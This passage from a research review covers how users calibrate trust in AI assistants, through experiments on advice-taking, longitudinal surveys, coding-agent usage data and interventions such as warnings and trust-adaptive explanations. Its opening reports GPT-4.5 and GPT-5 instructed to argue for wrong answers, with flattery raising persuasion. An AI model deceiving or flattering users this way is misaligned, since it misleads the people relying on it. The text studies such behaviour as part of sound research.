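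They could not tell why the adviser was wrong. The two ratings at the bottom of the table are almost identical in every group, although the errors came from instructions and the model could have answered most of the questions correctly. The reason for the errors matters because a user can reasonably ask an honest but mistaken assistant to check its work, while a deceptive one can use the extra conversation to mislead them further. But four errors are weak evidence of intent, since an honest adviser who guessed would get four in a row wrong about one time in 16.

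Jones and colleagues also had a newer model, GPT-5.5, label the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 disagreed with a participant, the odds of persuasion were about 1.5 times as high in conversations that contained flattery, such as "great logic!"

A model might compliment people who are already being persuaded. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the adviser's first message and adjusted for features of the participant's opening message, such as its length and whether it expressed disagreement. With these adjustments, the odds of persuasion were 2.5 times as high when the adviser used flattery. This is still a correlation, because nobody assigned the compliments at random. Flattery also can't explain most of the models' success. On the questions that both models discussed, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%, yet GPT-5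 was also highly persuasive.

### Hard questions and advisers told to persuade

The participants who got no feedback in these experiments were all psychology undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. They earned nothing extra for right answers, and people with more at stake might have watched the adviser more closely. The participants also had to choose between two options, so they couldn't answer "I don't know" or look for a third possibility.

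The advisers were also unusual. An ordinary assistant gives the answer it has settled on, whereas a model told to defend a falsehood sometimes gives up. On a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, but in 54% of conversations it conceded that the answer was day 9. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, although Experiment 4 left out the sourdough question. OpenAI has since superseded both models. Current ones make fewer honest mistakes on questions like these, but they may also defend wrong answers more convincingly. The results describe how people respond to bad advice and don't measure how often an ordinary user would receive it.

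Four conversations are also very few. A user who gets hundreds of answers in a year may come across contradictions or learn the right answer from someone else, and either could show that the assistant is unreliable without formal feedback. Earlier experiments on advice suggest when such indirect evidence is enough.

### How people learn about advisers without feedback

In one of those experiments, described by Jones and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to guess the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution. They also gave people an adviser's estimate with a range around it. People could judge the adviser to some extent without learning the right answer. A range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has little idea. A guess of 1450 is obviously bad, and a guess of 1778 may remind someone of a date they half know. A choice between two options gives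 no such hints, because a wrong answer can't be wildly wrong. A language model can also produce an explanation that makes an implausible answer seem reasonable.

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) studied another source of evidence, whether the adviser agrees with you. They had 46 people judge which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, then see the opinion of one of four virtual advisers and answer again. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. Each participant saw each adviser's opinion about 100 times, and half the participants received feedback. Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers had more influence on people's answers. Pescetelli and Yeung detected no difference between the two groups in how much the advisers' accuracy mattered, but with only 23 people in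 each group, they could have missed a moderate difference.

This works because accurate judges tend to agree with each other. On a question with two options, two people who make independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a is the user's own accuracy and b is the adviser's.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 90% of the time |
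|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 66% |
| 90% | 58% | 82% |

A user who knows the subject well can therefore tell the two advisers apart, but will underestimate both if they treat each adviser's agreement rate as its accuracy. A user who is guessing learns nothing about either adviser, however long they continue. Pescetelli and Yeung kept their participants' accuracy near 71% by adjusting the number of dots.

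People can judge an adviser better by taking their own confidence into account. If you are sure of an answer and the adviser contradicts it, the adviser is probably wrong, but you learn little from a disagreement when you were only guessing. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. It helps only if people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

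Jones and colleagues' participants could not use either method. In the first four conversations they were about 90% confident on average but right on exactly half of the questions, and the adviser agreed with them exactly half the time, however accurate it was. Someone who judged by agreement would have seen no difference between a perfect adviser and a useless one. The researchers balanced the design deliberately to control for learning from agreement. This makes the experiments a fair test of whether arguments alone can expose a bad adviser, and they provided little evidence that arguments can. The results apply best to subjects on which a user's confidence does not indicate whether they are right.

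That was true on these questions even without selection, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On subjects they know better, users would notice much sooner that an assistant was always wrong.

Judging an adviser by agreement works poorly when the adviser shares the user's mistakes. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately, so that one adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time. Without feedback, participants' ratings of the advisers' competence followed agreement, and accuracy had no detectable effect on them. Accuracy did slightly affect how much the advisers influenced participants. With feedback, accuracy had a much larger effect on the ratings, but agreement still raised them somewhat.

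In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people choose their adviser in nine experiments with 360 participants. After practising with two advisers, participants who got no feedback could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, but they leaned towards those who agreed with them. When participants had to choose between an accurate adviser and one who tended to agree with them, those with feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while the choices of those without feedback varied widely.

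Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people knew nothing about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them when they felt confident. The effect of this agreement changed once they saw figures for the model's overall performance.

### Checking one answer in five

Most users are between the two conditions that Jones and colleagues tested, because they check only some answers. What they learn depends on how they count the answers they didn't check.

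Suppose an assistant is right half the time and a user checks one answer in five, chosen at random. The user might take an unchecked answer as a success because nothing went wrong. All of the unchecked answers (80% of the total) then count as right, along with half of the checked ones (another 10%), so perceived accuracy settles at 90%. More generally:

perceived accuracy = 1 − share checked × (1 − real accuracy)

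If the user instead counts only checked answers, their trust moves in the right direction but takes five times as many answers to adjust. The table uses starting counts of 8 and 2, so both users begin with 80% trust.

| Answers received | Answers checked | Trust if unchecked answers count as right | Trust if they count as nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 2 | 85% | 75% |
| 50 | 10 | 88% | 65% |
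| 100 | 20 | 89% | 60% |
| 250 | 50 | 90% | 55% |

The first user's trust rises as the evidence against the assistant accumulates. The second user's is still 5 points too high after 250 answers.

In Experiment 2, participants couldn't check any of the adviser's answers. Persuasion showed no systematic change from one conversation to the next in any group. This favours the explanation that participants gave unchecked answers no weight when judging the adviser, which predicts that persuasion would stay level. If they had counted those answers as right, persuasion should have risen in every group, even with the adviser that was always wrong.

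This is weak support, because four unchecked successes would raise trust only from 80% to 86%, and an experiment with about 40 people in each group could easily miss so small a rise. Experiment 3 had one exception to the flat pattern. Without feedback, the always-right adviser's persuasiveness rose from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations, but the 100% comes from only 18 conversations. The always-wrong adviser did not become more persuasive, as it would have if users had counted every unchecked answer as right.

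Neither counting only the checked answers nor assuming the unchecked ones were right is always better, because people rarely choose what to check at random. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and a user checks the 20 that look most doubtful and finds 8 of the 10 errors. If the user counts only the checked answers, the assistant seems to be right 60% of the time, which is 30 points too low. Assuming the other 80 were right gives 92%, which is almost correct. Users who are good at spotting doubtful answers could therefore trust a good assistant far too little if they forget the answers they had no reason to check.

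## Whether weeks and months of use improve calibration

Someone who checks only a few of an assistant's answers learns about it slowly, but months of use could still teach them when to doubt it. They may trust it more or less, get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, or check it less often. Studies that follow users over time have mostly measured how much people trust the assistant, which is the easiest of these changes to ask about.

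A rise in trust is weak evidence of whether a user has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a new user accepts 70% of an assistant's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and six months later accepts 90% and 80%. A questionnaire would probably show higher trust. But at both times, the odds of accepting a right answer are a little over twice the odds of accepting a wrong one, so the user is no better at telling them apart.

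When users check fewer answers over time, their calibration may have improved or worsened. A newcomer who checks half of all answers at random catches about half of the errors. An experienced user who checks one answer in ten might catch most of the errors because they have learned where the assistant goes wrong, or hardly any because they have stopped paying attention. Researchers can tell these two cases apart only if they know which answers were wrong.

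### Stated trust over days and weeks

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) asked 71 computer science students to rate the same six statements about GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, three times. The students did this before a lecture on Copilot, straight after it, and after a 10-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a large program.

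Students' average agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot", on a scale from 1 to 5, went from 2.96 to 3.08 to 3.15 across three surveys. Shah and colleagues conclude that trust increased on average, but neither change was statistically significant. The clearest change was in students' agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next, which rose from 2.59 to 3.58 during the lecture and then to 3.83, though the second rise was not significant. Most of this increase therefore came from about an hour of teaching and practice, before the students had used Copilot for long.

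Although average trust barely changed, 39.4% of students said after the project that their trust had risen and 36.6% said it had fallen. All of them had the same assignment. Students whose trust rose mentioned correct code more often than anything else, and more than half of those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code. Both groups may have been responding sensibly to what they saw, but the researchers didn't compare students' trust with how often the code was right, or test whether students could predict where Copilot would fail.

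Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 27 users of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, over four weeks. The users adjusted their expectations, learned to phrase their requests differently and became more deliberate about when to rely on My AI. Their trust also depended on privacy concerns and on how far they trusted Snapchat itself. Their greater selectivity could be a sign of better resolution, but the reported findings rest on users' own accounts and don't compare their choices with My AI's accuracy. A user could become more selective without becoming better calibrated, for example by no longer asking about historical dates but still asking about medicines.

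Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations (plausible but false outputs) had affected their trust in language models. Among those who used such models, 49% reported no change in trust, 20% a small loss and 31% a significant loss. The researchers interpret this as recalibration. But they did not measure how accurate the models had been for these people, so they can't tell whether those who lost trust had trusted too much before or trust too little now.

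Participants answered only once, so the changes they reported also depend on memory. Some apparently lost trust during the survey itself, which included an example of a hallucination. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

Their accounts of checking need similar caution. In the survey, 38% said they always verified what they were told and 11% said they never did. Ryser and colleagues found that some people who claimed to verify everything also admitted accepting summaries uncritically. The researchers also cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The surveys covered different people and used different questions, but together they suggest that self-reports of checking are a poor substitute for records of it.

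Trust can also grow within one sitting. In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote an argumentative essay with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. After each exchange, they rated their trust in the model and their confidence that they could do the task alone (self-efficacy). On seven-point scales, trust rose by 0.111 points per exchange and self-efficacy fell by 0.115. Over an average session of 4.67 exchanges, trust rose by about one point relative to self-efficacy. If people weigh trust against self-confidence, as Lee found in the pasteurisation plant, both changes should make them rely on the model more.

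However, trust rose by at least two points for only 15.6% of participants and stayed roughly level for 76.5%. Those whose trust rose had started much lower (4.00 on average, against 5.96), while the rest had little room to go up. Park and colleagues did not test whether the extra trust was justified, and an essay has no answer key to check it against. A session with about 23 minutes of writing also cannot show whether the extra trust lasts until the next day.

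*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, but participants became less confident that they could prove its answers to harder problems correct. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, their belief that they had the right answer exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points.

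This was a small pilot, with 21, 36 and 23 participants in the three surveys, not all of them the same people. Daily use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first survey to 22 of 23 in the last, but the researchers ran no significance tests. At most, the results suggest that frequent use should not be treated as a measure of trust.

### One failure after a long good run

People who have used an assistant for months may react to an error differently from newcomers. In *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020) propose that partners build up relationship equity, meaning goodwill that grows with each good interaction and shrinks with each bad one. They count software agents as possible partners, and they draw on John Gottman's research on couples, which tracked positive and negative behaviour over time. The theory predicts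 that a failure can leave trust largely intact when partners have built up plenty of goodwill, but that even a small failure can damage trust when relationship equity is already negative.

The two-count model gives much the same prediction without assuming any goodwill. With starting counts of 8 right and 2 wrong, a user who has seen ten right answers in a row expects 90% of answers to be right, and one error lowers this to 86%. After 200 right answers in a row, one error lowers the expectation only from 99.0% to 98.6%.

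The two accounts differ in what else should affect trust. According to de Visser and colleagues, partners can also build equity through friendly talk or an apology, even though neither is evidence of accuracy. They suggest measuring equity as the area under a graph of the running total of good minus bad interactions, so the order of events should matter too. Ten good interactions followed by ten bad ones give an area of +100, and the reverse order gives −100, although the total ends at zero both times. The two-count model ignores order, so Nourani and colleagues' finding that early errors had a lasting effect fits relationship equity better.

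De Visser and colleagues present a theory but do not test it. The experiments on recovery after errors are too short to show how a single failure affects trust after months of reliable performance.

Continuing to trust an assistant after it makes an error can be good or bad calibration, depending on whether the assistant has changed. If it hasn't, one error after 200 right answers is little reason to doubt it. But if the company replaced the model the day before, that error may be the first sign that the old record no longer applies.

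### How experienced users supervise coding agents

Usage records show what people do rather than what they remember doing. Some of the most detailed records come from coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands themselves. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve each action by default but can let it work without asking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. The Decoder puts "experienced" at roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

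Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes, because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it and has less need to interrupt. The records also don't show how many uninterrupted turns contained errors the user missed.

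Figures from Anthropic's own staff come closer to measuring calibration because they include performance. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less makes sense as an agent gets better, but these averages can't show whether employees still stepped in during the sessions that needed it.

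Anthropic also argues that users give the agent less freedom than it could handle, which would be under-reliance. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But 99.9% of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, since the agent may finish a five-hour human task much faster. Users also have good reason to supervise the agent closely on tasks where it succeeds only half the time.

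*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer decline in scrutiny in code review. It analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents to public software projects. The table compares the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews.

| | Earliest tenth | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Changes approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
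| Revisions requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone. The AI agents also weren't submitting smaller changes, which would have been easier to approve.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers who had merely learned that the code was good would have kept inspecting it just as closely. This argument is weak. Reviewers often comment when they want something changed, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers read every line. Reviewers can also sensibly inspect less closely once an agent has proved reliable.

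Reviewers' median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. A growing backlog could explain this as easily as more careful reading. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality and that the agents received updates during the study. Counting the defects later found in approved code would help distinguish habituation from learning.

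### Who keeps using an assistant

People who distrust an assistant are more likely to stop using it, so experienced users are not a random sample of those who tried it. This can make a group look better calibrated over time even if nobody in it learns anything.

Suppose 100 people start using an assistant that is right 85% of the time. Half expect it to be right 90% of the time and half expect 50%, so the average expectation is 70%. Nobody changes their mind, but 40 of the distrustful users leave. The remaining 60 expect 83% on average, so in a survey of them, months of use would appear to have brought trust within two points of the assistant's actual accuracy.

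Leaving also makes under-trust harder to correct. People who stop using an assistant because they trust it too little see no more of its right answers unless someone else shows them, while those who trust it too much keep using it and have more chances to discover its errors. Five people in Ryser and colleagues' survey had never used a language model, and one explained, "I don't trust the quality", but the researchers asked them nothing further.

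Several of the other studies also left out people who had stopped using AI. Park and colleagues recruited only people who had used a language model in the past month. The 400 code reviewers were the most active of 2,494 in the dataset. Yu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by comparing reviewers with their own earlier behaviour, but their results still apply only to people who kept reviewing. The problem is greater for Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users, because people who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to give the agent freedom from the start.

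The students in Shah and colleagues' study had to use Copilot for their coursework, so those who distrusted it couldn't easily stop using it. This may partly explain why the students' overall trust barely rose on average. But with only one such study, the tool or the task could equally be the reason.

People also keep using assistants for reasons other than trust in their accuracy. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that feeling able to do more influenced people's continued use more than errors did. This challenges the idea, which goes back to Bonnie Muir's work on automation, that trust grows gradually with good performance and falls with failures. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), a field study by Kahr and colleagues found that logistics experts came to trust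 an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. Continued use despite errors can be well calibrated if people know which errors to expect and can correct them.

### When the assistant changes

Months of use may teach someone how reliable an assistant was before it was updated. When Google's AI answers improved from 85% to 91% correct on Oumi's test, for example, a user whose trust still matched the old figure would have trusted them six percentage points too little.

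With larger improvements, experienced users can end up less well calibrated than newcomers. Suppose two users each start with counts of 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones. One checks 100 answers from an old model that is right 70% of the time, and then expects 71% of answers to be right. A new model that is right 95% of the time replaces the old one, and both users check the same 100 answers from it. The experienced user now expects 82% to be right, while the newcomer expects 94%.

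Anthropic's data may show some lag between new model abilities and users' trust in them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest Claude Code turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was smooth. If users had responded to new abilities at once, we would expect jumps at each model release. But Anthropic also suggests that people were attempting more ambitious tasks and that the product was improving. The user base was growing quickly too, so the trend can't show that individual users were slow to adjust.

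Improvement can also lead to over-trust by making errors rarer. A user who checks one answer in five at random will find an error about once in every 33 answers if the assistant is right 85% of the time, but only once in every 500 if it is right 99% of the time. After months without finding an error, that user may stop checking. Complete trust would then overestimate the assistant's average accuracy by only one percentage point, but the user would accept every remaining error, including any on questions where mistakes have serious consequences. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. Both effects are plausible, but direct evidence from people who have used successive language models is hard to find.

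*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested more directly what happens when an update changes which cases an AI gets wrong. Online workers judged whether 150 imaginary objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also choose to have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and workers could learn which objects it tended to get wrong, such as blue squares.

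Halfway through, some workers got a version that was right 85% of the time. When the new version made no new kinds of error, performance improved. When it made errors on objects the old one had judged correctly, workers did worse than those who kept the old version, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The payments show why discerning users have the most to lose. The table gives earnings per 100 objects in an extreme case, in which all of the new version's errors are on objects the old version got right.

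| User's rule | Old version, 80% right | New version, 85% right |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0¢ | 100¢ |
| Accept only where the old version was reliable | 320¢ | 20¢ |

The update helps the person who never learned anything about Marvin, but the person who did learn loses nearly all their earnings. Good resolution can therefore depend on one version of a system, while a general level of trust does not.

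Bansal and colleagues also trained simple prediction models on real data and then trained replacements on more cases. The replacements were better overall, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases their predecessors had got right. These models were far simpler than language models, so the figures don't indicate how much a modern assistant's errors change between versions.

Users may not realise that they need to relearn anything when a model changes. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath*, had people search for matches to eight historical photographs while the system switched at random between face recognition models released in 2017 and 2021. Participants were not told about the switches and had difficulty noticing them. In a second study, ten regular users of a website for identifying people in American Civil War photographs compared an old and a new model for two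 weeks. They developed conflicting theories about how the models behaved, even though they could switch between the two themselves.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. Comparable experiments with language models are hard to find. Such an experiment would need to record how often the same people accepted right and wrong answers before and after an update.

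## What makes calibration faster or more accurate

Using an assistant doesn't reliably teach people when to doubt it, so researchers have looked for ways to help. Some methods change people's expectations before the first answer. Others change the cues in an answer, make people pause before accepting it, or give them more feedback afterwards.

A remedy should reduce over-reliance without raising under-reliance by as much. But even one that passes this test can lead to worse decisions if the assistant is usually right, just as doubt added at random can. Suppose a warning lowers over-reliance by 10 percentage points and raises under-reliance by 5. If an assistant gets 50 of 100 answers wrong, its users accept 5 fewer wrong answers and reject 2.5 more right ones. If it gets only 10 wrong, they accept 1 fewer wrong answer and reject 4.5 more right ones. When both mistakes are equally harmful,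 the warning helps only if the assistant's accuracy is below:

fall in over-reliance ÷ (fall in over-reliance + rise in under-reliance)

Here that is 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. Experimenters often make half of the advice wrong, so remedies that mainly make people suspicious look better than they would with a good assistant.

### Describing performance in advance

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether a better introduction to an AI system improves calibration. In this preregistered study, 418 adults in the United Kingdom judged 15 predictions by a system that checks photographs for melanoma, a skin cancer. Each photograph came with a melanoma score, a score for the prediction's likely reliability, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, both on scales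 from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates earned a bonus.

The introduction told everyone in simple terms how accurate the system was overall. The rest depended on the group.

| Group | What the introduction added |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two predictions the system was confident about |
| Negative examples | Two predictions it was not confident about |
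| Full disclosure | One of each |
| Limitations | One of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction |

Learning about the limitations raised trust. Ratings during the task averaged 73 in the limitations group and 67 in the low-information group. Positive and negative examples had similar effects. It is less clear whether the limitations group was also better calibrated. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust with six measures of the system's performance, and the two groups differed significantly on three of them.

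The researchers predicted that calibration would improve over the 15 cases, but they found no evidence that it did. Trust fell slightly, though this was no longer significant once they accounted for the type of introduction. They couldn't fit a reliable model of calibration over time, so some improvement may have gone undetected. But participants never found out which predictions were right, and Jones and colleagues' experiments suggest that people learn little about an adviser's reliability without such feedback.

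Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust was from the system's performance, and the introduction about 3%. However, the system performed better on some sets than on others, so this distance would have varied between sets even if everyone had given a rating of 70 without looking. The two effects were much closer in size for the trust ratings themselves, where the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%.

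The study measured trust and not acceptance, so we can't tell from it whether over-reliance or under-reliance changed. An older driving study came closer to measuring behaviour. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, Khastgir and others found that explaining what an automated vehicle could and couldn't do raised trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, and reduced accidents with the less capable one.

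In principle, performance figures are the fastest way to calibrate trust, because they give a user the results of other people's checks. Suppose a user has starting counts of 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones and wants to ask about drug interactions. Learning that the assistant got 110 of 200 such questions right should lower the user's expected trust from 80% to 56% at once, without the user having to check 200 answers. People may not give a stated figure that much weight, though. Ventura and colleagues cite experiments in which the accuracy people observed often affected them more than the accuracy they were told. The figure also has to cover the type of question the user is asking and the current version of the assistant.

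### Teaching people how assistants fail

General lessons about AI have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The others read only a short general introduction.

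Students who read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right solutions, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. Taken at face value, the text raised under-reliance much more than it lowered over-reliance (18 points versus 7), but with so few students, the true effects could be quite different.

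Puppart and Aru mention two earlier experiments in which short texts worked better. Chiang and Yin found that a warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data reduced over-reliance, and Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error. Unlike a general warning that "ChatGPT can be wrong", a warning about where a system fails at least gives people a reason to treat some answers differently from others.

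Practice may also help more than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

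| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 79% | 74% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 67% | 52% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 28% | 59% |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Acceptance fell a lot for poor prompts and a little for good ones, as it should with a useful remedy, but the difference between the two falls was not itself significant. The workshop group's judgements of whether the chatbot's replies were correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been good, which is better evidence of improved resolution. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop, and the analysis left out 27 pupils who attended it but missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond two days.

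Even much longer training does not fully protect people from wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who got error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

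Training can also succeed without making people use AI less. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students' AI literacy predicted how they relied on language models, but not how much. A drop in pupils' chatbot use would therefore be the wrong measure of whether a school's course worked.

### Warnings, highlighted words and hidden answers

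Other remedies change the answer itself. Wording that matches a model's confidence looks promising in simulations, and tools for checking answers made people more sceptical of false health information. Changing a sycophantic assistant's tone or labelling it as AI did not stop its agreement from swaying people.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three such changes in a preregistered experiment with 400 Americans. Participants answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right. The first group saw it unchanged. The second also saw a disclaimer with an instruction to verify the information. The third saw the advice with the model's low-probability words highlighted. The fourth saw an argument that only implied an answer.

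The table covers cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 34% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer implied | 37% | 42% |

Highlighting and implied answers reduced over-reliance the most, but they also seem to have made people reject more right advice. Only the disclaimer improved both figures, which is surprising because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. It may have prompted people to read the argument again. But the improvement was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues made several such comparisons. The disclaimer also had no clear benefit in a second task, estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a warning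 that never changes, and each participant saw this one only four times.

In the jar task, the implied answer showed GPT-4o's working but left out the last calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who ignored good advice rose from 9% to 33%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took over their first guess. Some probably decided the calculation wasn't worth doing. By the formula above, this remedy would help only if the advice was better than people's own guesses in fewer than about 54% of disagreements.

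The changes did little to improve people's confidence in their answers. On the logic questions, participants gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after making the right choice.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing steps interrupt a quick decision, for example by requiring a person to answer before seeing the advice or to say why the advice might be wrong. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which these steps reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but users found the most effective ones frustrating. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing made over-reliance worse in some studies, and that doctors can tire of alerts.

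People who answer before seeing the AI's advice have something to compare it with, which participants in the film experiments often lacked. But people who answer first often give good advice too little weight, as they did in Logg and colleagues' experiments. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, and participants who received unchanged advice still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

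Extra thinking time doesn't necessarily make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Puppart and Aru's study, students who took longer over wrong solutions accepted fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41), but those who took longer over right solutions also rejected more of them (0.35). The slower students may just have been more sceptical. In the film experiments, paying people for accuracy, which also encourages care, reduced errors but didn't come close to eliminating them.

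### Stepping in when trust is very high or very low

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested giving opposite kinds of help to users who trust an AI too much and users who trust it too little, instead of applying the same remedy to every answer. Participants answered 30 questions with advice from a simulated AI. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each question, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

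Doctors' trust in the AI after one question predicted how much they relied on it for the next. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's right diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. The correlation between their level of trust and how often they switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations look stronger than they would for single decisions because the researchers first averaged the decisions at each level of trust. They may also partly reflect stable differences between trusting and distrustful people.

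The researchers then made the AI respond to the trust ratings. When a participant's rating was 4 or lower, the AI explained why its answer might be right, and when it was 9 or 10, the AI explained why its answer might be wrong. The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance and the opposing ones reduced over-reliance. The sum of the two rates also fell, so reducing one error did not increase the other by as much. In one experiment, 60 people answered the science questions with help from a real language model, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. The table again covers only cases where the participant and the AI initially disagreed.

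| | Ordinary advice | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final decisions correct when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Explanations helped less when everyone saw them on every question, and showing doctors supporting explanations every time made them less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always get explanations see more misleading ones and stop believing them.

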